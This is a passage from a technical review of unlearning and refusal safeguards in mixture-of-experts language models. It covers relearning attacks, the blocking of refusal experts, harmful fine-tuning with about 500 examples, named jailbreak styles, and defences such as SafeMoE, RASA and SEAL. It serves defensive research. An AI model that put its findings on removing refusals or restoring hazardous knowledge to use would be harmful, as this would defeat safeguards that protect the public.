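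Resistance to prompts is weak evidence of erasure. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025), gradient ascent reduced the forget-set score of Yi-6B, a dense model, from 78.9 to zero. Changing the prompts did not restore the score, but further training brought it back to 78.2. In *UnlearningSoup* (2026), retraining also restored removed information much more effectively than prompt attacks did.

### Does retraining restore the knowledge?

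Retraining, often called relearning, is a stronger test because it can undo both bypassing and suppression. Bypassed knowledge should be especially easy to restore, since the original experts are intact and a small change to a router can make it select them again.

There is some evidence from a mixture-of-experts model, but it doesn't cover expert-targeted methods. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* reports results from fine-tuning Qwen3.5-35B-A3B after unlearning biosecurity knowledge. RMU, the best conventional method in the comparison, lowered accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 83.2% to 44.1%. Standard fine-tuning on 250 million tokens then raised it to 78.3%.

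This was not a brief retraining test, and RMU had already left the model 19 points above chance. Still, a developer who fine-tuned the released model for an ordinary purpose could unintentionally restore most of the hazardous knowledge. The published experiments on SEUF, TRACE and GRIP do not include a retraining test, so it is unknown whether these methods would resist retraining better.

Other studies, mainly of dense models, found similar reversals. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) measured relearning on WMDP using its own scoring scale. The last column of the table below gives the share of the lost score that relearning restored.

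| Study and method | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After retraining | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, gradient ascent | 78.9 | 0.0 | 78.2 | 99% |
| *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, gradient ascent | 5.21 | 1.53 | 4.88 | 91% |
| *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?*, NPO | 5.21 | 0.98 | 5.01 | 95% |
| *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, RMU | 83.2% | 44.1% | 78.3% | 87% |

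These figures alone do not prove that the knowledge survived. If the retraining data includes the answers, the model may be learning them again. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses a better design, taken from earlier work by Deeb and Roger. It splits the forget set into two parts, 80% and 20%, that share as little information as possible. The researchers unlearn both parts, retrain on the larger one and test on the smaller. If the model can again answer questions about the smaller part, it probably did not learn those answers from the retraining data.

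*Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (2025) shows how this can happen in two small artificial tasks. After the researchers made a model unlearn two parts of each task, relearning one part restored 93% of the original performance on the other in a classification task and 73% in a simple language-modelling task.

*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) bears more directly on the concern about hazardous knowledge. It tested models after representation misdirection, the family of methods that includes RMU, and found that fine-tuning on a few samples related to the forget set fully restored the removed knowledge. Training on biology even restored some cybersecurity knowledge, which biology texts could hardly have taught. RMU pushes all forget text towards the same meaningless vector, so learning to undo this for one subject may also undo it for another, as we would expect if the knowledge was suppressed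 rather than erased.

Unrelated samples did not restore the knowledge in that study. The fine-tuning of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B may have had a larger effect because it used much more data, or because some of the data was related to biology.

A model's score can rise after retraining even when no knowledge survived. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) includes a control that most of the other papers lack, a model that never learned the forget set. The researchers used facts about invented authors and a dense model with about a billion parameters. They retrained on half of the removed authors, tested on the other half, and averaged the results over three retraining runs. The table shows word overlap with the correct answers.

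| Model | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Never learned the removed authors | 0.372 | 0.353 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.000 | 0.290 |
| Gradient difference | 0.244 | 0.389 |
| NPO | 0.288 | 0.321 |

The jump from zero to 0.290 after gradient ascent probably reflects a repaired ability to write plausible answers rather than recovered knowledge, because the control, a model that never learned about these authors, scored higher. Gradient difference ended slightly above the control, as did IdkDPO, another method in the study, at 0.361. SimNPO, a variant of NPO, ended well above it at 0.489, but it had removed much less knowledge and scored 0.591 before retraining. Facts about one invented author reveal little about another, which may be why retraining restored less here than it did for biology and cybersecurity.

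The test was also fairly weak. Even the model that had learned all the authors and never unlearned them fell from 0.831 to 0.537 after the same retraining, so training on one half damaged its knowledge of the other. The unlearned models could have lost some surviving knowledge the same way.

Damage to a model's general abilities can also make unlearning look more resistant to retraining than it is. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), retraining raised the forget accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 27 points after RMU and by 30 after a variant of it. Models that had lost their general abilities regained much less, because they could no longer answer questions well on any subject. Ordinary unlearning often causes this damage in mixture-of-experts models, so researchers who test retraining need to report utility alongside forget accuracy.

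The test could be more specific in a mixture-of-experts model. Researchers could retrain only the routers on part of the forget set, keeping the experts and all other weights frozen, and then test the model on the held-out part. If it recovered those answers, and a model that had never learned the material could not produce them after the same retraining, the knowledge must have survived in the experts or elsewhere in the frozen weights. Retraining the experts as well would show how much more is recoverable.

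## How easily does fine-tuning undo safeguards in these models?

Fine-tuning can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to have removed. It can also undo the training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Unlike true unlearning, refusal training leaves the knowledge needed to answer those requests in the model, so fine-tuning can remove the refusals without changing that knowledge.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tested how fine-tuning changes gpt-oss-120b, the company's open mixture-of-experts model with about 120 billion parameters. The released model scored about zero on a set of long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the researchers trained a private copy to stop refusing and to do better at biology, it scored above 20%, the human experts' score.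 The released model never refused on cybersecurity tests, and further training barely raised its scores on them.

A model can score zero because it refuses to answer, even if it still has the knowledge. To find out whether unlearning has removed that knowledge, researchers need to test a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

### Does refusal depend on a few experts?

In *SAFEx*, Lai, Liao and colleagues (2025) looked for safety-critical experts in four models. They compared the experts that the router used most for plainly worded harmful requests with those it used most for jailbreaks, the same requests reworded to get past the safeguards. To avoid choosing experts by chance, they ranked the experts on several samples and kept only those near the top every time.

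The researchers assumed that experts used heavily for both kinds of request detect harmful content. To check, they trained simple classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts using one expert's output at a time. The classifiers worked better with these experts than with randomly chosen experts nearby. The outputs therefore carry information about whether a prompt is harmful, although the model may not use it when deciding whether to refuse.

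The researchers treated experts used heavily only for the plain requests as candidates for controlling refusal. They blocked the router from selecting these experts and measured the share of harmful requests the model refused. The last column shows the refusal rate for jailbreaks with no experts blocked.

| Model | Experts blocked | Share of routed experts | Refusals before | Refusals after blocking | Refusals of jailbreaks |
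|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 12 | 0.2% | 93.6% | 71.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 5 | 0.3% | 87.4% | 65.0% | 52.0% |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 5 | 0.3% | 85.2% | 64.4% | 52.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 2 | 0.8% | 70.8% | 51.2% | 47.0% |

Blocking a handful of experts lowered the refusal rate by about 20 percentage points in every model, a large effect for so small a change. But each model still refused about three-quarters as many requests as before, so most of the refusal behaviour did not depend on these experts alone.

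An ablation on Qwen3-30B-A3B suggests that the choice of experts matters. Without repeated sampling, the method chose 15 experts, and blocking them lowered refusals by only 7 points. A better control would block several random sets of experts that process about as many tokens as the chosen ones.

The selection rule may also pick experts that aren't specific to refusal, because it doesn't exclude those that are just as active on harmless requests. Lai and colleagues found that harmless requests used much the same experts as harmful ones without a jailbreak. Some of the "refusal" experts may therefore process ordinary wording, which jailbreaks often lack. Blocking them could reduce refusals by making the model worse at understanding requests in general. Measuring the model's general performance alongside its refusals would help to show whether this happens.

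Jailbreaks lowered refusals by 48.4 points in Qwen3-30B-A3B and by 27.8 points in the dense Qwen3-32B. Lai and colleagues attribute the gap to the mixture-of-experts design. However, the dense model uses almost ten times as many parameters per token, which could also make it harder to jailbreak.

Lai and colleagues also tested a repair based on merging weights. They trained LoRA adapters on the refusal experts, on both groups of experts or on all experts, then combined the resulting weight changes by subtraction, targeting the refusal experts. If training on unsafe answers moves an expert's weights in one direction, moving them the opposite way should strengthen refusals. The researchers report that this improved refusals under adversarial prompts without retraining the full model. Anyone who has the weights can still fine-tune the model again.

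### What happens to the routing of harmful requests?

Blocking experts is an artificial intervention, but fine-tuning could have a similar effect if it sent harmful requests to different experts. Kim, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, measured this change, which they call safety routing drift. For a harmful request $x$, let $p_i$ be the share that a layer's original router gives expert $i$, and $q_i$ the share after fine-tuning. The drift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

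$$d(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

It is zero if the shares have not changed. The researchers measured it at the last token of the request, just before the model starts to reply.

Unlike routing stability, drift counts changes in the shares even when the same experts stay selected. In the four-expert example, lowering expert 1's score from 1 to −0.05 replaces it with expert 4, but the drift is only 0.08. Raising expert 3's score from 2 to 3 leaves experts 3 and 1 selected, yet the drift is larger, at 0.10.

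Kim and colleagues fine-tuned OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite on two datasets. One contained about 5,500 ordinary instructions and answers. The other contained 5,000 conversations with summaries and 500 harmful examples, which made up about 9% of the data. They then tested the models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. The harmfulness score is the percentage of replies that Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, classified as unsafe.

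Drift and harmfulness rose together in both cases. The harmful examples had a much larger effect, but even ordinary data made the models less safe. Developers who fine-tune a model with no harmful purpose could therefore weaken its safeguards by accident.

The correlation between drift and harmfulness was strong and statistically significant, but it is weak evidence that drift causes the harm. Both quantities grow during training, so they would correlate even if neither affected the other. Measurements from successive steps of one training run are also not independent, so the significance tests overstate the correlation's significance. Intervening on the routing provides better evidence.

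### How does SafeMoE hold the routing in place?

Kim and colleagues' defence, SafeMoE, adds a penalty for drift. With $D_h$ for a set of harmful requests and $M$ for the number of layers, the penalty is the average drift

$$L_{\text{reg}} = \frac{1}{|D_h|\,M} \sum_{x \in D_h} \sum_{l=1}^{M} D_{\text{KL}}\!\left( p_\tau^{(l)}(x) \,\Big\|\, q_\tau^{(l)}(x) \right)$$

where the subscript $\tau$ means that the router's scores are divided by a constant, the temperature, before the softmax. A low temperature makes the penalty concentrate on the experts with the highest scores. In the four-expert example, a temperature of 0.5 raises expert 3's share from 0.644 to 0.865 and cuts the combined share of the two unselected experts from 0.119 to 0.018.

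Computing the penalty at every training step would be slow, so SafeMoE alternates between two kinds of training:

1. Before fine-tuning, it runs the original model on 100 harmful requests and stores the router's shares in every layer.
2. It fine-tunes the model on the user's data in the usual way.
3. After each pass through the data, it trains briefly on the harmful requests to lower the penalty.

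The main experiments made three passes through the data, so the correction ran only about three times. The correction needs no model answers to the harmful requests because the penalty applies only to the routing.

SafeMoE and GRIP both try to keep the router's choices stable. GRIP does this for retained text, by restricting or correcting the router's weights. SafeMoE does it for harmful requests and can adjust any weight that the fine-tuning trains, so unlike freezing the router, it can correct drift that starts in earlier layers.

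Each cell in the table gives the score before fine-tuning, after ordinary fine-tuning and after fine-tuning with SafeMoE. The fine-tuning data included the 500 harmful examples. The second task was writing database queries.

| Model | Harmfulness, summaries | Task score, summaries | Harmfulness, queries | Task score, queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 0 / 62 / 5 | 31.8 / 49.3 / 48.9 | 0 / 64 / 17 | 43.0 / 58.5 / 59.0 |
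| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 / 49 / 0 | 36.6 / 50.4 / 50.6 | 3 / 37 / 1 | 38.4 / 70.2 / 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 0 / 70 / 1 | 34.0 / 52.0 / 51.0 | 0 / 72 / 4 | 29.6 / 70.1 / 69.1 |

SafeMoE removed most of the added harmfulness in every case, although OLMoE still gave unsafe replies to 17% of the requests after training on database queries. Task performance fell by at most one point, partly because Kim and colleagues chose the lowest temperature that kept the loss to about 1%.

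SafeMoE had the lowest harmfulness score in all six comparisons with four defences designed for dense models. One of these, SafeInstr, which mixes safe examples into the training data, worked fairly well on Qwen1.5-MoE, with scores of 11 and 8, but left OLMoE at 46 and 41. On HEx-PHI, a second set of harmful requests, SafeMoE lowered the scores of the three models fine-tuned on summaries from 33–83 to 3–10.

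The team then fine-tuned five larger models on 500 harmful examples alone. For these models, it measured utility by accuracy on 570 questions from a corrected version of MMLU.

| Model | Total parameters | Harmfulness | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | about 20 billion | 2 / 84 / 7 | 85.4% / 77.5% / 79.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 1 / 67 / 4 | 89.6% / 89.1% / 88.8% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | about 42 billion | 2 / 83 / 2 | 83.3% / 80.7% / 81.4% |
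| Llama 4 Scout | about 109 billion | 7 / 79 / 3 | 90.4% / 89.5% / 89.8% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 billion | 7 / 78 / 8 | 78.9% / 66.5% / 78.4% |

These results cover larger models than most research on expert-targeted unlearning. The defence brought every model close to its original harmfulness score. Differences of a few points mean little, since each point is one reply out of 100. The utility tests don't show whether the defended models refuse more harmless requests than before, which would be a drawback for users.

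Fine-tuning OLMoE with LoRA took 809 seconds on average, and SafeMoE added 17 seconds, or about 2%. The increase was similar when Kim and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights.

Drift was largest in the upper half of OLMoE's 16 layers. Applying the penalty to those layers alone worked about as well as applying it to all 16, while applying it only to lower layers was much less effective. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is because models typically distinguish harmful from harmless requests only after the middle layers.

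### Does SafeMoE work because of the routing?

When Kim and colleagues trained all of OLMoE's weights, harmfulness rose to 58 with ordinary fine-tuning but only to 2 with SafeMoE. Training could have changed every expert, including the safety-critical ones, yet the model stayed safe when SafeMoE's penalty held its routing in place. The researchers take this as confirmation that routing is central to safety.

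However, the penalty may preserve more than the routing. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, each layer's router computes 128 scores from the vector that reaches it, which has 2,048 numbers. Keeping the router's shares close to their original values in 48 layers therefore also limits how much the vectors can change. If the vectors for harmful requests carry a signal that leads to refusal, SafeMoE could preserve that signal directly, regardless of which experts process it.

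A version of the forced-routing test could separate these explanations. Researchers could run a model that harmful fine-tuning has made unsafe on harmful requests, using the expert selections and routing weights from before fine-tuning. If the model refused again, the change in routing would have caused the loss of refusals. If it still complied, the cause would be the changed experts or something else, and SafeMoE's success would need another explanation.

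Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Safety-Sensitive Expert Behavior in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* that small changes to a few experts can remove refusals while leaving routing largely intact, which suggests that stable routing does not guarantee safety.

This is compatible with SafeMoE's results because a layer's output depends on both which experts run and what they compute. As in the earlier erasure example, training can change an expert's output while that layer's router still selects it. Later routers then receive changed vectors, though the change may be too small to change which experts they select.

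A defence that monitors only the router can therefore miss a loss of refusals. A low drift score means that harmful requests still reach roughly the same experts, but those experts may no longer behave as before. Similarly, a penalty on drift prevents only damage that involves drift. Kim and colleagues tested SafeMoE against standard fine-tuning on partly or wholly harmful data. Such training changes the routing as a side effect, so the tests do not show how well SafeMoE would work when the routing hardly changes.

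A provider could detect more of the ways fine-tuning can undo safeguards by also testing the fine-tuned model's replies to harmful requests and comparing its experts' outputs with those of the original model. Testing replies is the most direct check because it can detect lost refusals wherever in the model the change occurred, but it can miss behaviour that the test requests don't trigger.

Who controls the training matters more than the choice of defence. Kim and colleagues designed SafeMoE for companies that fine-tune models on customers' data and can add its penalty themselves. Anyone fine-tuning an open-weight model can leave the penalty out. SafeMoE can still keep well-meaning developers from weakening refusals by accident.

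### Is it cheap to remove refusals?

Removing refusals can require changing few parameters or using little data, computing time or money, but a method that needs little of one may need a lot of another.

Studies that target particular experts emphasise the share of parameters involved, which is a poor guide to the computation required. Lai and colleagues blocked 0.2% to 0.8% of the routed experts without any training, and Zhang and colleagues report the share of parameters they changed. Training a few experts still requires running the whole model on every example and passing gradients back through many frozen layers. ESFT, for example, saved far less training time than you would expect from its small share of trained parameters.

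Kim and colleagues provide the clearest figures on how much data is needed. Fine-tuning on 500 harmful examples made all eight models much less safe, whether or not the examples were mixed with ordinary data. In OLMoE, harmfulness rose steeply with the proportion of harmful examples. The researchers did not look for the smallest number that would work, so fewer than 500 may be enough.

Kim and colleagues also report that fine-tuning OLMoE with LoRA took 13.5 minutes on one data-centre GPU and gave a harmfulness score of 62. Training all the weights took just under two hours on four GPUs, about 35 times as much GPU time, and gave a score of 58. Training many more weights did not remove more of the safeguards. OLMoE has only 6.9 billion parameters, and larger models take longer.

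Kim and colleagues' experiments on small models took little data and computing time, but their cost in money has not been measured. Wallace and colleagues mention a budget of at least a million dollars, but they assumed a capable attacker could spend this on both removing refusals and improving dangerous skills, so it is not an estimate for removing refusals alone. Rental prices also vary, and failed attempts and the staff needed to run them add to the total.

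### How much does targeting experts add?

Ordinary fine-tuning can undo safeguards without targeting particular experts. It raised the harmfulness scores of Kim and colleagues' eight models to between 37 and 84. Wallace and colleagues describe earlier research showing that supervised fine-tuning can remove the safeguards of any open-weight model, including dense ones. The vulnerability therefore does not depend on having experts, and hiding which experts are safety-critical would do little to protect a model.

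Targeting experts could still matter in other ways. It might leave fewer changes to store, do less damage to other abilities, or be harder to detect from the routing. Detectability is the most relevant to defenders because it affects what they need to monitor.

To measure the added effect, researchers would need to compare training chosen experts with training random ones and with ordinary LoRA, using the same data and computing time, and report both refusals and utility. Random experts are an important control because they produced most of the improvement when Wang and colleagues used ESFT to teach skills. The same could be true of removing refusals. Comparing mixture-of-experts models with dense models of similar size and training would show whether the architecture makes safeguards easier to remove. The jailbreak results for the two Qwen3 models don't answer this, because they come from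 changing prompts rather than fine-tuning.

### What did OpenAI find in its own worst-case tests?

Wallace and colleagues note that developers of open models have often estimated the risk of misuse by measuring the share of unsafe requests that the released version refuses. This measure leaves out how the model behaves after someone fine-tunes it. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested private versions of gpt-oss-120b that its researchers had trained to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity.

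The attempt to remove refusals cut the refusal rate on unsafe prompts to nearly 0%, while the model kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. By contrast, Kim and colleagues' fine-tuning lowered the utility of the smaller gpt-oss-20b by almost eight points. Because removing safeguards does not always weaken a model's other abilities, developers cannot count on such losses to deter misuse.

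Adding dangerous capability was harder. In biology, the fine-tuned model scored one point above OpenAI's o3 on one internal test and below it on the others. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four external tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, it performed about as well as o3 on average, and about 3 to 5 points better than the open model DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing.

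In cybersecurity, the fine-tuned model scored below o3 on every test. Its small improvement on professional-level hacking challenges was within the margin of error. In simulated computer networks, no model completed an attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues attribute most failures to general weaknesses such as poor time management, which specialised training did little to fix.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the fine-tuned model had not reached the company's "High" capability level in either area, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats. The results contributed to the decision to release the model.

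The tests may have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues say that their training data was small and incomplete, that they gave the model fairly simple tools, and that further pretraining on biological data might add knowledge. OpenAI had filtered hazardous material out of the original training data and roughly halved the amount of some biological data. That reduction does not seem to have removed much capability, since gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without it.

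The comparison with other open models may instead overstate gpt-oss's added risk, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models for harm. Their worst-case scores could be higher than the reported ones.

The conclusion also applies only to one model and to the alternatives available in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues warn that each release in a series could add little risk over the previous one, but that the series could eventually reach the High level. They expect that even small open models may eventually reach that level. Removing refusals from a more capable model could expose dangerous abilities it already has, even if fine-tuning adds none.

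## Can safety training be aimed at particular experts?

Safety training usually adjusts a whole model so that it refuses harmful requests. In a mixture-of-experts model, this could fail in the same way as unlearning, with the router learning to send harmful requests to experts that already lead to refusals and the experts responsible for unsafe answers remaining unchanged. Two methods published in 2026 try to prevent this. RASA retrains the experts that jailbreaks activate unusually often, and SEAL trains the shared experts, which process every token.

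### Does ordinary safety training take a shortcut?

Liang, Wang and colleagues (2026) call this kind of rerouting an alignment shortcut in *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models*. They looked for it with a variant of the forced-routing test. They trained OLMoE to refuse jailbreaks, updating all its parameters, and then ran the trained model on jailbreak prompts. It used the original model's expert selections to process each prompt and its own selections to generate the reply.

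The three jailbreaks tested were FlipAttack, which scrambles the characters of a request; DeepInception, which wraps the request in nested stories; and Persuasion, which rewrites it as a persuasive appeal. The table gives the percentage of replies that GPT-4o-mini judged harmless.

| Jailbreak | Original model | Full training, own routing | Full training, original selections | RASA, own routing | RASA, original selections |
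|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FlipAttack | 47% | 99% | 61% | 100% | 94% |
| DeepInception | 10% | 100% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| Persuasion | 24% | 100% | 55% | 100% | 96% |

Restoring the original expert selections removed between half and three-quarters of the gain from full training. The rest survived, so full training had also changed the experts. Liang and colleagues report a similar drop in Mixtral 8x7B, of about 40 points.

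Liang and colleagues' version of full training was unusually destructive, though. In an ablation, full training on DeepInception prompts left OLMoE refusing every harmless question in an over-refusal test and scoring about zero on MMLU. Developers normally mix harmless conversations into safety training to keep the model helpful, but Liang and colleagues seem to have used none. Training that pushes a model to refuse everything may change how it routes text in ways that more careful training would not.

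RASA's small drop is also weaker evidence than it looks because RASA, like GRIP, keeps routing close to the original.

### How does RASA retrain the experts?

RASA repeats four steps, three times over:

1. It pairs each harmful request in plain wording, which the model refuses, with a jailbreak version that works. It rechecks the pairs in every round and drops any in which the model no longer behaves this way.
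2. It scores each expert by its activation frequency on jailbreaks minus its frequency on plain requests, and selects the highest-scoring 10% to 15%.
3. It trains only the selected experts to answer the jailbreaks with refusals, keeping the routers frozen. Another language model writes the refusals, in varied wording so that the experts do not memorise one template.
4. It freezes the experts and trains the routers to treat jailbreaks more like the plain requests.

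The fourth step lowers the same kind of divergence as SafeMoE's penalty, but it compares the router's average shares for a batch of jailbreaks with its average shares for the matching plain requests.

Liang and colleagues call the experts they select safety-critical, but they select them in the opposite direction from SAFEx. SAFEx's candidates for controlling refusal were the experts that plain harmful requests activate more than jailbreaks do.

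The third and fourth steps work against each other, because one trains refusal into the experts that jailbreaks tend to use and the other steers jailbreaks away from those experts. The router step could in principle become a shortcut of its own, but it had little effect. Jailbreaks used the retrained experts only 5% to 7% less than before, compared with 15% to 18% less after full training.

The ablations also suggest that the safety gains come from training the experts. When the team trained only OLMoE's routers, harmlessness was 18% on FlipAttack and 8% on DeepInception, no better than in the original model. When it trained only the experts, harmlessness on the jailbreak used in training was between 88% and 100%. Liang and colleagues argue that the router step also helps against unfamiliar jailbreaks, but their figures give little support for this. After training on FlipAttack, Qwen3-30B-A3B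 gave harmless replies to 50% of DeepInception prompts with the router step and 90% without it.

### How well did RASA work?

In the main comparison, two models were trained on all three jailbreaks and tested on 100 harmful requests not used in training. The baselines were SafeMoE and SteerMoE, which makes the router less likely to choose certain experts while the model runs, without changing any weights. Over-refusal is the share of harmless questions in XSTest that a model refuses. These questions superficially resemble harmful ones.

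| Model and method | FlipAttack, harmless | DeepInception, harmless | Persuasion, harmless | MMLU | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 47% | 10% | 24% | 38% | 17% |
| OLMoE, SteerMoE | 50% | 13% | 27% | 38% | 17% |
| OLMoE, SafeMoE | 53% | 18% | 30% | 34% | 22% |
| OLMoE, RASA | 100% | 100% | 98% | 42% | 24% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, original | 4% | 4% | 9% | 74% | 5% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, SteerMoE | 7% | 8% | 11% | 74% | 6% |
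| Qwen3-30B-A3B, SafeMoE | 12% | 8% | 13% | 75% | 23% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, RASA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 81% | 24% |

RASA made both models refuse nearly every jailbreak. A second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, rated OLMoE's replies only four or five points lower. RASA scored at least 97% on Mixtral 8x7B, with an over-refusal rate of about 19%.

SafeMoE is not a natural comparison here because its penalty preserves how a model routed harmful requests before fine-tuning, and these models were already failing on the jailbreaks at that point.

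RASA also made the models refuse more harmless questions. Qwen3-30B-A3B's refusal rate on these questions rose from about 5% to nearly 25%, while full training raised it to between 50% and 97%. General ability did not fall much on any benchmark, and some scores rose by up to nine points. Liang and colleagues do not claim that RASA taught the models anything, since its training data has no general material. The unexplained gains suggest that these scores are noisy enough to hide small losses.

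Protection depended heavily on whether the model had seen the jailbreak in training. Qwen3-30B-A3B trained on Persuasion alone gave harmless replies to none of the FlipAttack prompts and 6% of the DeepInception prompts. After training on all three jailbreaks, OLMoE also resisted new harmful requests in the same formats, scoring 87% to 99% on a separate set.

Liang and colleagues also built an attack that uses full access to the model's internals to search for prompts that avoid the retrained experts. It succeeded 85% of the time on the original OLMoE, 60% after full training and 12% after RASA. Conversations that lead up to a harmful request over several turns were harder to stop. A version of RASA adapted to these conversations gave harmless outcomes in only 45% to 55% of cases against an attacker that adjusted its approach during the conversation.

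### Did RASA find the right experts?

To test the selection, Liang and colleagues put the original weights back into the selected experts of the finished OLMoE model. Harmlessness fell from 100% to 31%, compared with 92% when they restored an equal number of random experts. But RASA had trained only the selected experts, so most of the random ones still had their original weights and restoring them did nothing. The test does show that most of the protection was in the trained experts' weights and not in the router. Another test shows the same thing, since copying the retrained experts into the original model raised harmlessness from 10% to 74%.

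Training random experts from the start is a better control. On OLMoE, it matched RASA against whichever jailbreak was used for training and did much better against the others. But it raised over-refusal by a further 22 to 72 points across the two models and usually lowered scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods. RASA's expert selection therefore helped mainly by limiting side effects, as ESFT's did.

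Liang and colleagues interpret the random result as another case of the alignment shortcut, but there may be a simpler explanation. Randomly chosen experts probably process more ordinary text, so training them to refuse also affects ordinary questions. The experts RASA selects may respond to the odd form of a jailbreak, such as scrambled characters, which ordinary questions lack. This would explain both the lower over-refusal and the poor transfer between jailbreaks. Testing harmless requests in the same jailbreak formats would help show whether the retrained experts respond to harmful content or to the format.

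RASA's selection was also less specific than its description suggests. It chose 128 of OLMoE's 1,024 experts for each training batch, and the choice changed from batch to batch. Over a whole run it selected 234 to 265 different experts, with 86% to 96% of them in the first four layers and none in the last ten. The first four layers contain 256 experts, so RASA trained roughly 200 to 250 of them at some point. It would be useful to compare RASA with training every expert in those layers, which might work just as well without any selection.

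### Why put the safeguard in the shared experts?

RASA's retrained experts can help only if the router selects them. *SEAL* (Meng, Hindriks and colleagues, 2026) avoids this dependence on the router by training the shared experts, which still run even if a jailbreak changes every routed expert selected.

Shared experts process every token, but they do not alone determine whether the model refuses. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model refuses whenever the outputs of its shared and routed experts add up to a negative number. The shared experts contribute −2 and the usual routed experts −1, so the model refuses. A jailbreak that brings in routed experts contributing +3 raises the total to +1, and the model complies even though the shared experts' contribution has not changed. Training the shared experts to contribute −4 would restore the refusal, but a prompt that reached routed experts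 contributing more than +4 would still overcome it. The shared experts' output also depends partly on routing, because their input includes the results of routing in earlier layers.

Models that already have shared experts can still become less likely to refuse harmful requests when their routed part changes. In *SafeStart*, Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues (2026) studied the common practice of running fewer routed experts per token to make a model faster. In Qwen1.5-MoE, which has shared experts, using three routed experts per token instead of four raised the rate of harmful replies to one type of jailbreak from 46.6% to 65.0%, while the MMLU score fell by less than two points. Harmful replies also rose in OLMoE but fell in Qwen3-30B-A3B, neither of which has shared experts.

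When models ran with fewer experts, the way they weighted those experts predicted a loss of safety better than whether they had shared experts. Every model that used raw router shares as weights became significantly less safe at some reduced number of experts. Of the four that renormalised the shares, only one became significantly less safe, and only once its accuracy had collapsed. With raw shares, dropping an expert shrinks the total contribution of the routed experts. Potraghloo and colleagues found that this shrinkage alone increased harmful replies in the three models most affected.

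### What does SEAL train, and how well does it work?

SEAL adds rank-64 LoRA adapters to the shared experts in every layer and freezes the rest of the model. It trains between 0.06% and 0.25% of the parameters. The training data consists of 41,251 harmful or sensitive prompts, each with a safer reply $y_w$ and a less safe one $y_l$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard form of preference training, then minimises

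$$-\,\mathbb{E}\,\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)} \right] \right)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\pi_0$ is the original model. The loss falls as the safer reply gains probability relative to the less safe one, compared with where each started. Unlike RASA, SEAL needs no collection of successful jailbreaks.

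A variant, SEAL++, first finds the units inside the shared experts that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts, usually 1% to 3% of them. It then penalises changes to the weights linked to those units, so that the new training does not overwrite existing safeguards.

Meng and colleagues tested four models of 14 to 35 billion parameters, all with shared experts. The table shows the share of requests each model complied with in its original, SEAL and SEAL++ versions, in that order. For the last column, the team fine-tuned each version on 300 harmful examples before testing it.

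| Model | Plain harmful requests | Jailbreaks | After malicious fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 27.5 / 15.6 / 13.1 | 66.4 / 57.5 / 56.5 | 86.9 / 74.3 / 72.5 |
| DeepSeekMoE 16B | 61.3 / 8.5 / 9.9 | 70.1 / 46.8 / 46.7 | 94.1 / 86.5 / 87.5 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 20.7 / 2.4 / 1.8 | 53.6 / 33.8 / 33.2 | 77.8 / 48.9 / 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 5.8 / 1.1 / 1.7 | 31.9 / 24.0 / 22.8 | 53.2 / 47.1 / 33.8 |

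SEAL greatly reduced compliance with plain harmful requests. It helped less against jailbreaks, and Qwen1.5-MoE still complied with more than half of them. SEAL++ made little difference to compliance with either.

The method also clearly failed on one model. Meng and colleagues simulated an attacker who switches off safety-related units in the routed experts. On DeepSeekMoE, SEAL++ reduced compliance with plain harmful requests under this attack from 74.2% to 14.0%, even though it had trained no routed expert. On Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, compliance rose from 5.9% in the original model to 13.2% and 15.3% in the defended versions. This model's shared expert is less than a tenth as wide as the one in Qwen1.5-MoE, and the team suggests that most of its safeguards lie in the routed experts. Training the shared expert may have altered routing or activations that those safeguards relied on.

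### Are shared experts a better place than routed ones?

Meng and colleagues compared the two locations on Qwen1.5-MoE, using the SEAL++ training settings throughout.

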